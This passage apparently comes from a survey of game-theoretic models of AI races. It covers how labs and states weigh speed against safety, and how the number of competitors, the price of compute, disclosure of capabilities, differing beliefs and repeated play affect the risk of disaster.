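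This is close to Tan's suicide region, except that the severity of the catastrophe now affects behaviour, because labs choose how careful to be. If each lab lost 10 instead of 1 in a disaster, two labs would spend about 4 percent of their budgets on speed instead of 20 percent. The critical size also depends on this loss. It is six labs if the loss is a quarter of the value of winning, and it falls towards two as the loss grows. We therefore can't tell from the number of frontier labs alone whether the industry is above or below the critical size.

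### When more resources make labs safer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom once AGI arrives depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy summary, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can spend more on both safety and capability.

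The example shows why the two could change together. Suppose the timing of AGI now matters because labs discount the future by 10 percent a year, and spending on speed also determines how soon AGI arrives. Each lab then spends a share (1 − *U*)/4 on speed, where *U* is its expected payoff from the race. A lab with better prospects spends a smaller share on speed because it has less to gain from ending the race early.

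Larger budgets bring the outcome closer, so the labs discount it less. This raises *U* and makes them more careful if they expect to gain from the race, and does the opposite if they expect to lose. With three labs, *U* is zero, so the size of the budget makes no difference.

The smaller of two budgets would produce AGI in ten years on average if a lab spent it all on speed, and the larger would do so in one year. With two labs, the larger budget lowers the risk of disaster from 24 to 21 percent, but with four it raises the risk from 26 to 27 percent. These effects are small, but a limit on resources would be counterproductive with two labs and helpful with four. Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

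### The price of compute

Jensen and colleagues had already found that cheaper compute can make labs either safer or more dangerous, for a different reason. Each of their labs buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. With *X* for the amount of compute put to each use,

performance = *B* × *X*(performance)^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = *A* × *X*(safety)^α / performance^θ

The exponent α measures how well safety improves with compute, and β measures how well performance does. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. When the labs are identical, a higher price of compute makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

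Suppose α and β are both one half, so that quadrupling the compute for performance doubles performance. If labs quadruple their compute for both uses, the extra safety work doubles the odds of safety, but the system's greater capability divides them by 2^θ. When θ is 1, the two effects cancel. When θ is 2, the odds of safety halve, so cheap compute is dangerous. When θ is one half, the odds rise by about 40 percent.

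In the worked example, the effects cancel exactly because risk depends only on how a lab divides its budget. A regulator considering a tax or cap on compute would therefore need to know how many labs are racing and how well safety work keeps up with capability. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. They tested their claims by computing equilibria for many parameter values but did not prove them.

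Their results on subsidies are less intuitive. A regulator can make disaster as unlikely as it likes by giving one lab cheap enough compute, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured lab is free to be careful. A smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely. Subsidising the lab that fears disaster more can also backfire, since its rival then gives up safety to keep up. For many parameter values, it is better to subsidise the lab that fears disaster less, because the other lab will give up less safety to compete.

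### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Gan tries to measure how much each reason for racing contributes to the race. In the model, three labs develop AI through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers.

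He asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe for labs to accept it. Labs that discount the future by 0.25 percent a month and act together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points. Discounting is their only reason to hurry, because one of them gets the prize either way.

A lab acting alone also improves its odds of winning the prize by arriving sooner. That advantage is worth 2.5 percent a month to the lab, which brings its total gain from speed to 2.75 percent a month. A catastrophe would hurt all three labs equally, but each lab counts only its own third of the harm. The lab will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces the risk of catastrophe by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points.

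| Reason to race | Contribution, in points of risk per month |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 |
| Ignoring harm to the other labs | 0.5 |
| Contest for the prize | 7.5 |

The next table shows what this does to the pace and the risk.

| | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
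| Labs follow a common pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction that a common pace would achieve. If labs first start to take into account the harm they do to one another, removing the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction. The order matters because the effects of the contest and of ignoring harm to other labs multiply. A lab that ignores two thirds of the harm gives every advantage of speed three times as much weight relative to the harm. Gan averages the results from the two orders and attributes 65 percent of the reduction to removing the contest.

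The contest's share is large partly because of how he chose the numbers. He assumed that racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that figure. He did not measure how strongly the AI market rewards being first. Anything else that makes real labs hurry, such as pressure from investors or a belief that the danger is small, would therefore count as part of the contest.

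The belief about danger matters most. The 75 percent risk at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that risk is 25 percent instead, the contest's average share drops to 44 percent. If it is below about 12 percent, the labs don't choose the assumed research share, however strong the contest is. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median risk estimates are 5 to 10 percent but, like Aarne and Petrie, expects the risk to be higher in a race.

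The fixed split between speed and safety is also open to question. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that a lab can take compute for safety from its customers instead of from research. In the same 75 percent scenario, doing this early in the takeoff period cuts the risk to 51 percent without delaying any new capability, while customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during that period. Safety therefore need not slow a lab down, though a lab in a contest might still refuse to divert the compute because customers bring in revenue.

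### Whether more labs always mean more danger

In Gan's model, the risk also rises as labs join, from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Polborn, who later co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, two rivals are the worst case, and adding more reduces recklessness.

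In Polborn's model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and a catastrophe occurs if the loosest restrictions fall short of some unknown requirement. A player that is stricter than its rivals loses ground without making anyone safer, so all players end up equally strict, and the player that most wants to win determines how strict they can be. With more players, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins, but the first player to loosen its restrictions still adds the full risk. In Polborn's formula, a third player reduces the pressure to loosen restrictions if the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe, and increases it if the gain is larger.

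The models disagree about the effect of adding labs because they treat the danger from a losing lab differently. In the worked example, a careless lab does harm only if it wins, so each lab has less reason to be careful as the number of labs grows. In Polborn's model, a careless lab endangers everyone even if it loses. Gan assumes that each lab contributes a smaller share of the risk when there are more labs. When he fixes the risk per lab instead, the incentive to race is strongest with three labs, but total risk still rises with each added lab up to five, the most he calculates.

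### Why a lab might ask for regulation

In the worked example, two selfish labs each expect a payoff of 0.2 when they race. If a rule held both to spending 10 percent on speed, each would expect 0.35. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to do this would not hold, but both labs would vote for an enforced rule.

A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than all the labs slowing down together. In Gan's calibration, if one of three labs adopts the common pace, the others cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three adopt that pace, the risk falls to 6 percent. The rule would also have to limit speed, because if every lab had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety but could set its own pace, the labs would raise their research share to 75 percent and the risk would still be 54 percent.

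Lab leaders who warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in building AI may be acting consistently. In the Harris School of Public Policy summary, Bueno de Mesquita says that calls for industry-wide rules need not be purely public-spirited, because common limits reduce the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety. This shows only that a selfish lab could ask for regulation, since a lab that cared about everyone would ask for it too.

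Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, thinks that AI CEOs' claims of altruism are sincere, even though their selfish interests favor the same actions. Drawing on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose, he describes Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk as each believing that the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. In a model, such a belief would make winning worth more to a lab, so the lab would race harder for unselfish reasons and might still want a rule that bound its rivals.

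Labs could also want rules that keep competitors out. Cowen agrees with his co-blogger Alex that the standard account of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, does not fit this case, but the worked example is consistent with that account. If a licensing rule reduced the field from three labs to two, each remaining lab's expected payoff would rise from 0 to 0.2, and the risk of disaster would fall from 25 to 20 percent. A lab could therefore support the rule either to shut out a rival or to make the world safer.

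Even voluntary restraint would not show whether a lab was selfish, because a selfish lab can gain from some restraint. If one of the two labs could credibly commit to spending 12 percent on speed, its rival would cut its own share to about 17 percent, and the first lab's expected payoff would rise slightly, to 0.22. Committing to 5 percent would give it an expected payoff of only 0.18, so a selfish lab would not go that far. To tell whether a lab's restraint was selfish, an observer would have to know how the lab valued winning and disaster and how it expected its rival to respond.

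## What players know about each other

A rival judging a lab's restraint has the same gaps in its knowledge as an outside observer. A player may be ignorant of at least four things: its own capability (how far its resources and ideas will take it towards advanced AI), its rival's capability, its rival's payoffs, and how dangerous the technology is.

Such ignorance can keep a race going. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States hurried to build partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. They quote Albert Einstein as saying, in a 1947 issue of Newsweek, that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

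In the RAND model and the model by Roussel and colleagues, players know their own capability, their rivals' capability, the payoffs and the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see each other's internal progress only after a lag, so part of a rival's capability is hidden. The main models of ignorance vary what players know about their own and their rivals' capability, but still assume that everyone knows the payoffs and the danger.

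### Three levels of knowledge

The first of these models appears in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works equals the winning team's safety level; otherwise, it causes a disaster.

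A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The other important number, µ, measures how much natural differences in capability matter compared with cutting corners on safety. When µ is 4, the largest possible gap in capability is four times what a team could gain by giving up safety entirely.

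Armstrong and colleagues find the equilibrium for three levels of knowledge. In the table, *x* is the winner's capability and Δ is the gap between the two most capable teams. Safety levels are capped at 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | µ / (*en*) |
| Only their own capability | *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1) |
| Everybody's capability | Δ / *e* |

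The first formula comes from comparing what a team gains and loses by lowering its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *es* more than losing, because the team would get *s* from its own AI and (1 − *e*)*s* from that of an equally careful rival. The expected gain is therefore ε*es*/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* is µ/(*en*).

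The third formula depends on what the second-placed team would have to do to overtake. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ to win, and winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when *s* falls to Δ/*e*, and at that point the second team stops trying to overtake. A leader with a small lead therefore has to choose a low level of safety to stay in front.

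The next table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Teams that know nothing are always the safest. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which route would lead to it. The comparison between the last two columns is more useful today. Knowing the rival's capability usually raises the risk, and nearly triples it when enmity is 1 and µ is 4.

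Two examples show why, both with enmity at 1 and µ at 4. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 3.5 and 3.4. If each knows only its own capability, it concludes that it is probably well ahead and has little to gain by cutting corners, so it chooses full safety. If both capabilities are public, the leader, only 0.1 ahead, cuts its safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. Suppose instead that the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.1. If each team knows only its own, the leader fears it is behind and accepts a 40 percent risk of disaster. If both are public, the leader knows it is safely ahead and takes no risk.

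Disclosure therefore reduces risk when the teams are unequal and increases it when they are close. It does harm on average in this example because close teams are more common than pairs of weak ones. Public knowledge leads to risk when the two capabilities are within 1 of each other, which happens 44 percent of the time, while private knowledge leads to risk when both are below 2, which happens only 25 percent of the time. As µ grows, the chance that the teams are close falls roughly in proportion to 1/µ, while the chance that both are weak falls in proportion to 1/µ².

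For the same reason, adding teams can make a race safer when each knows only its own capability. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because the best of five teams is rarely weak. When µ is 1, the same change raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share what they know when enmity and µ are both low, and keep it secret when either is high. They admit that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

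### When the stronger team can lose

An early draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) identifies two extreme assumptions behind this result. The first is that the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. The second is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Dropping the first assumption reverses the 2016 result.

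In the published version, Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the rest of the set-up for two states but make the outcome depend partly on luck. A state whose score is ahead by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*mk*)), where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. Roussel and colleagues use the same formula, with σ in place of 1/*m*. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 2, 65 percent when it is 6, and 88 percent when it is 20. The original model is the case where *m* is infinite.

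When µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge if *m* is above about 6, and safer if *m* is below that.

The change is easiest to see in two states that know they are exactly level. Each chooses a safety level of 2/(*em*) in equilibrium, so with enmity at 0.9 the chance of disaster is 89 percent when *m* is 20 and 56 percent when *m* is 5. The chance falls to zero when *m* is about 2.2, because cutting corners no longer gives either state much of an advantage. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly to a fall in *m*. A weak state cannot tell whether its rival is out of reach, so it keeps taking risks it would give up if it knew.

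The threshold of 6 applies only to the values Emery-Xu and colleagues chose. At those values, the 2013 formulas give a 49 percent risk under both private and public knowledge, so the harm from disclosure fades again as *m* becomes very large. When µ is larger, as in most rows of the table above, the harm persists even when the better team always wins.

Dropping the second assumption, so that the loser's carelessness also adds to the risk, makes all three settings more dangerous. Each state then controls less of the total risk and has less reason to be careful. With enmity at 0.9, two states that know nothing about capability would choose 45 percent less safety if the winner and loser contributed equally to the risk than if only the winner contributed, provided that neither starts at full safety.

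Whether labs or states should disclose their capabilities therefore depends partly on how predictable progress is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as research matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing openly. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the work was secret. The 2022 draft suggests that an AI race is more decisive if progress comes mainly from adding computing power to known methods than if it depends on finding new ones.

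The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use support the model less well. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without offering proof, and the United States, believing it was far behind, built 40 long-range missiles by 1961. It then learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify the missile race as a large gap under private information, where proof of a Soviet lead might have discouraged the Americans. They classify the space race as a small gap under public information, because the Soviet Union proved its lead by launching Sputnik and the United States launched a satellite four months later. But the Americans hurried in both cases, and the model explains both only because the gap is classified as large in one and small in the other.

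The model also takes as given how much states know about each other. A state cannot spy on its rival or choose to reveal a strength or hide a weakness.

### Leaders and laggards

In both models so far, states choose once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), lets two states wait and learn. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see the other's level. In every round, a state either deploys the technology or waits, and its knowledge may rise by chance. A state at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version available to it or a weaker one that it understands better. A state that reaches level 3 can win without risk of disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster costs both states 1.

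A laggard will gamble if it hates losing and has a real chance of winning. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits, and that rushing carries a 20 percent risk of disaster. If rushing also gives it a 10 percent chance of winning, rushing is the better choice only when enmity is above two thirds; with a 40 percent chance, that threshold falls to one third. This calculation leaves out later rounds, but it matches what Stafford and colleagues find in the full model, where a weak or only moderately hostile laggard waits until it has caught up, while a capable and hostile one cuts corners and may push the leader to do the same.

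In that second case, the danger falls when the laggard catches up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a tie is the most dangerous position when capabilities are public. The models differ because a state can wait in the later one, while the earlier one has no later round to wait for. When two states in the later model are level, each is equally likely to master the technology first, so a state that waits can still win.

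States in Stafford and colleagues' model always know their relative positions, so the paper does not compare disclosure with secrecy. But its result qualifies the claim that revealing a gap calms a race. Disclosure has that effect when the gap is wide enough for the laggard to give up, but it could provoke the laggard if the gap is moderate and the rivals are bitter.

In the same model, safety research can make a disaster more likely. With enmity at 0.3, if deploying their most powerful version carries a risk above about 20 percent, states hold back while one of them is ahead, and deploy only the safer version if they then draw level. If the risk is below about 17 percent, they deploy the most powerful version at every stage. Cutting the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore raise the overall risk of disaster. Larger improvements reduce the overall risk, and the improvement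 needed is smaller when enmity is high, because hostile states would deploy anyway.

### A rival that may be ambitious

Each of these states is certain of what its rival wants. In the RAND example, *A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = 0.3 and the shared cost *c* is 2. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries know all these values, but the example can also show what changes when one country is unsure what the other wants.

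Suppose instead that country 1 has these payoffs but is unsure about country 2. A cautious country 2 has the same payoffs and will hold back. An ambitious country 2 will accelerate whatever country 1 does, perhaps because it puts the shared cost at only 1. Let *r* be the probability that country 2 is ambitious. As before, country 1 gains 1.6 by accelerating and loses 2 if its rival would have held back, so its expected net gain is 1.6 − 2(1 − *r*). Country 1 would hold back if it were sure that its rival was cautious, but it accelerates if *r* is above 0.2. For any shared cost *c* above 1.6, this threshold is 1 − 1.6/*c*, so if the shared cost were 4, country 1 would hold back unless *r* was above 0.6.

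In the example so far, only one country is unsure about the other. Suppose instead that each country may be cautious or ambitious, and each thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the other is ambitious. Both are cautious 56 percent of the time, and even then they race, because 25 percent is above the switching point. An observer who saw only the race might conclude that it was a prisoner's dilemma, though both countries would have preferred joint restraint and each would have kept an agreement if it trusted the other to do the same.

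Country 1 also has to consider what its rival thinks of it. Suppose country 1 is 90 percent sure that country 2 is cautious, but knows that country 2 thinks there is a 30 percent chance that country 1 is ambitious. A cautious country 2 would then race out of fear, so country 1 should race too. More generally, a country that is 90 percent sure its rival is cautious should hold back only if it is about 89 percent sure that a cautious rival would hold back.

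A rival learns nothing when a country says it is cautious, because an ambitious country would say the same. A cautious country wants to be believed because its payoff is 6 if both countries show restraint and 4 if both accelerate. An ambitious country that puts the shared cost at 1 also wants to be believed, because its payoff from accelerating is 6.6 against a trusting rival and 5 against a suspicious one. A country can show that it is cautious only by letting its rival check or by doing something that an ambitious country would lose too much by copying.

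### How dangerous the technology is

Uncertainty about the danger has little effect if both countries share it. In the RAND model, payoffs fall in direct proportion to *c*, so a country that thinks *c* is equally likely to be 1 or 3 makes the same choice as one that is sure it is 2. Uncertainty starts to matter when players can learn more before they choose.

Learning more can leave both countries worse off. Suppose they both think *c* is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and both hold back whenever joint restraint is an equilibrium. Without more information, they act as if *c* were 2, hold back and get 6 each. Now suppose a reliable public test reveals *c* before they choose. If it is 3, they hold back and still get 6 each. If it is 1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both accelerate and get 5 each. The test lowers their average payoff to 5.5, because half the time it removes the fear that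 had kept them from racing.

A test can also raise the countries' payoffs. If *c* is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the average of 1.5 is below the threshold of 1.6, so without a test they race and expect 4.5 each. With a test they hold back half the time, and their average payoff rises to 5.5. Testing therefore helps when countries would otherwise have raced, and hurts when they were already worried enough to hold back. This does not make ignorance a sensible policy for a real government, which has other uses for the knowledge, such as making its systems safer.

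Real tests are also less informative than this one. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats the results of dangerous-capability tests as a lower bound on what AI systems can do. A positive result shows that a system is at least that dangerous, but when a result is negative, the testers may have missed something. If two states took a negative result as proof of safety, they could relax as Stafford and colleagues describe even though the technology had not become any safer.

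### When the evidence is shared and the disagreement remains

Abraham and colleagues list "incomplete information" and "differing perceptions" as separate limitations of their model. Incomplete information means that a country lacks information its rival has. Differing perceptions means that both have the same information but draw different conclusions from it.

Players could plausibly perceive the same situation in AI differently, because so much depends on judgement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI capabilities can't be counted like planes or missiles, and predicts that different parties will reach different conclusions about the balance of power. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that one side may see aggression in what the other considers reasonable hedging, and that communication cannot entirely remove such differences.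 Neither measures how much actual governments' perceptions differ.

Game theorists usually assume that players start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before anyone sees any evidence. Any later disagreement must then come from players having seen different evidence. The alternative is to give players different priors. Suppose that acceleration lowers each country's payoff by 4 if advanced AI is dangerous and has no effect on it otherwise. Country 1 initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI is dangerous, and country 2 thinks the chance is 50 percent. Both then see a test result that is twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't.

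| | Country 1: chance of danger | Country 1: expected cost | Country 2: chance of danger | Country 2: expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 0.8 | 50% | 2 |
| After one result | 33% | 1.33 | 67% | 2.67 |
| After two such results | 50% | 2 | 80% | 3.2 |

Each country responds to the evidence correctly. After one result, both have seen the same things, but country 1's expected cost is still below the threshold of 1.6, so it accelerates, and so does country 2. Sharing information has not prevented the race. Country 1's expected cost crosses the threshold only after a second result, and even then country 1 will hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that country 2 will.

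A model that attributes disagreement to ignorance would mislead here because it treats a rival's opinion as evidence about the danger. If country 1 thinks that country 2 is worried because of a secret test, it should become more worried itself. But if it thinks that country 2 started with a more pessimistic prior, the worry helps it predict how country 2 is likely to behave but isn't evidence about AI. Opening laboratories to each other's scientists can resolve disagreement caused by ignorance, but countries with different priors need either much more evidence or an agreement that both would accept for different reasons.

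Such an agreement may be easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose two countries agree to pause until AI systems pass a set of tests. Country 1 expects the systems to pass soon, so it thinks it will lose little by pausing. Country 2 expects them to fail, so it thinks the pause will last as long as the danger does. Each may therefore think the agreement favors it. If their disagreement came from private information instead, each would have to ask what the other knew that made it so willing to sign.

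Different priors can explain almost anything, because a modeller who chooses each country's starting beliefs freely can produce a race or a pause from the same payoffs and evidence. Abraham and colleagues avoid this by giving both countries one shared assessment, which makes their model easier to test against other assumptions but rules out a race caused by disagreement alone. A modeller who drops the shared assessment needs independent evidence of what each government believes, and should report how close the beliefs would have to be for the result to change. In the example, if country 1 had started at 30 percent instead of 20 and trusted its rival enough, it would have held back after a single test result.

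## How models make restraint and promises credible

A country can promise to go slowly whether or not it intends to, so a rival should believe the promise only if the country will still be better off keeping it when the time comes. In the RAND example with a shared catastrophe cost *c* of 1, two countries that keep to the baseline pace get 6 each, but either could get 6.6 by accelerating alone, so neither's promise is credible. To make it credible, a modeller has to add something that outweighs the extra 0.6. Rivals can threaten to race in return, an outside body can punish whoever breaks the promise, or inspectors can detect cheating early enough for others to respond.

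### The threat of a permanent race

Threats of future racing are awkward to apply to AGI, because its arrival ends the game and any chance to punish. Abraham and colleagues therefore analyse a repeated game of uncertain length. In each round, both countries choose a pace. With probability *p*, AGI does not arrive and they play another round. If it does arrive, they receive the payoffs from the one-shot game.

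In rounds without AGI, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress. Each gets *C* if both keep to the baseline and *D* if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets *F*. They use the same threat as in the ordinary repeated game, which game theorists call a "grim trigger": once either accelerates, both do so until AGI arrives. After some rearranging, the condition for this threat to sustain restraint is

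*c* + (*C* − *D*) × *p*/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*)

The left side is what a country loses by starting a race, which is the harm from catastrophe plus any difference in interim returns for as long as the race lasts. The right side is what it gains in the one round before its rival responds.

If all the interim returns are equal, the condition in the running example simplifies to *c* > 1.6(1 − *p*). With *c* at 1, the threat works as long as AGI has less than a 62.5 percent chance of arriving in any round, even though the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. Repetition helps because a player that cheats improves its odds of winning for only one round but bears the catastrophe cost no matter when AGI arrives.

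A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice and respond to a rival's acceleration. Suppose AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving each year. The threat works if countries notice within a year, but if they need three years, AGI has a 66 percent chance of arriving first, and the threat fails. Abraham and colleagues make the general point that punishment requires some way of detecting that a rival has stopped cooperating.

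They also find that if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, restraint can hold as long as *C* is greater than *D*. But *D* could easily exceed *C*, since faster progress gives companies better products to sell. In that case, a more distant AGI can make restraint harder. If *C* is 0.1, *D* is 0.2 and *F* is 0.4, restraint holds when AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in each round. It fails when the chance is 10 percent, because the countries would enjoy the higher returns from racing for longer.

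The model keeps *p* the same whatever pace the countries choose, so acceleration changes who is likely to build AGI first but not when it arrives. This simplification matters for anyone using the model to argue for a slowdown, because a joint slowdown in the model makes AGI safer but does not delay it.

### Pacing the frontier

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms over time, with a danger that depends on how far capabilities have outrun safety. A firm's capability grows by one unit for each year it works at full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises by *g* units a year, where *g* is between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike, at a constant or rising rate called the hazard. A firm's profit grows with its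 own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks with its rival's, at a smaller rate β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm always works at full speed. A pacing firm does so whenever it is behind. When it is ahead, it may go some distance past the safety threshold, but then it stops until its rival or the threshold catches up. If two pacing firms are level with each other and with the threshold, both advance at speed *g* and stay safe indefinitely.

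The simplest case is a constant hazard λ everywhere above the threshold. If both firms start on the threshold and discount the future at a rate *r*, the value of each strategy, as a multiple of a firm's current annual profit, is

joint pacing = 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

joint racing = 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Joint pacing is at least as good for each firm as both running at full speed when λ, the hazard it removes, is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). In an example where *g* is 0.5, α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and *r* is 0.25, a firm that slows from full speed to half speed gives up 0.25 in annual profit growth. If its rival slows too, it gets 0.15 back. Joint restraint therefore costs each firm 0.1 and is worthwhile if it removes a hazard of at least 0.1, or roughly a 10 percent chance of disaster per year.

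This comparison of joint payoffs also determines whether pacing can be an equilibrium. If one firm starts racing, its rival immediately does the same, so the first firm never gains a lead and gets the payoff from joint racing. It has no reason to start racing if joint pacing gives it a higher payoff.

The comparison does not settle whether the firms will pace. A leader whose rival is certain to keep racing gets nothing in return for slowing down, so it loses the full 0.25. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.25 here.

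| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 10 | Racing |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 6.7 | 2.9 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.05, no threat can sustain permanent pacing, because both firms prefer to race. At 0.15, the firms face the same problem as countries in a coordination game, and each will slow down only if it expects the other to. At 0.30, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. In the RAND model, racing always remains an equilibrium, because a country that holds back while its rival accelerates does not reduce the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that stops at the threshold removes the danger until its rival catches up.

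It is hard to judge whether these hazards are realistic. A disaster in the model is any event that permanently ends both firms' profits, which could be much less severe than human extinction. Even so, a lab that put the total risk at 5 or 10 percent, spread over many years, would be in the top row. The cutoffs also depend on how quickly progress raises profits, and the numbers here are only illustrative.

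If the firms are already above the threshold, pausing does not end the danger, because their existing systems remain risky until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.15, two level firms would wait at most about 15 months for safety to catch up, and at a hazard of 0.30, up to about 34 months. Otherwise, they would do better to race on. A call to slow down can therefore come too late to be in the firms' interest, even if both would have gained from pacing had they started earlier.

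Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoff for pacing falls from 0.1 to 0.04, and racing stops being an equilibrium at 0.1 instead of 0.25. But in this model, safety advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do and uses none of their resources. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, safety work uses labs' compute, and a lab can cut that work to move faster.

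Cooperation between profit-maximising firms can also be unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh show that for some parameter values, including a hazard of 0.15 in this example, the firms can sustain an arrangement in which they take turns developing at a risky speed and both earn more than they would by pacing. Each tolerates the other's turn because its own will come. The public would bear the extra danger without sharing in the profits.

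### When progress is hidden

In the model so far, each firm sees immediately when its rival speeds up. Real labs use AI models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh represent this by making each firm's capability visible only after a lag. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds.

In the example, a firm that races unseen for one year gains half a year's worth of full-speed progress on its rival. The rival then races too but cannot close the gap, and the first firm's profits stay 16 percent higher than in an even race. The table gives the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium, calculated from the paper's formula.

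| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 5 months |
| 0.12 | 11 months |
| 0.15 | 28 months |
| 0.20 | 71 months |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint. Above 0.25, a firm would keep to the safe pace even if it could never see what its rival was doing, because getting ahead is no longer worth the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. In their model, disclosure lets a rival respond to cheating, which makes cheating less attractive. They suggest an "embedded evaluator", an outside organisation such as METR that works inside a lab and tracks its research. *Racing to the Precipice* models a different kind of disclosure, in which revealing capabilities often makes a close race more dangerous. Teams in that model choose their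 safety level once and cannot respond to what a rival does later.

The version with a lag probably understates the danger of secrecy, because internal systems in that version pose no risk until a firm deploys them. A real system could cause harm while still inside the lab that built it.

### Fines for breaking a promise

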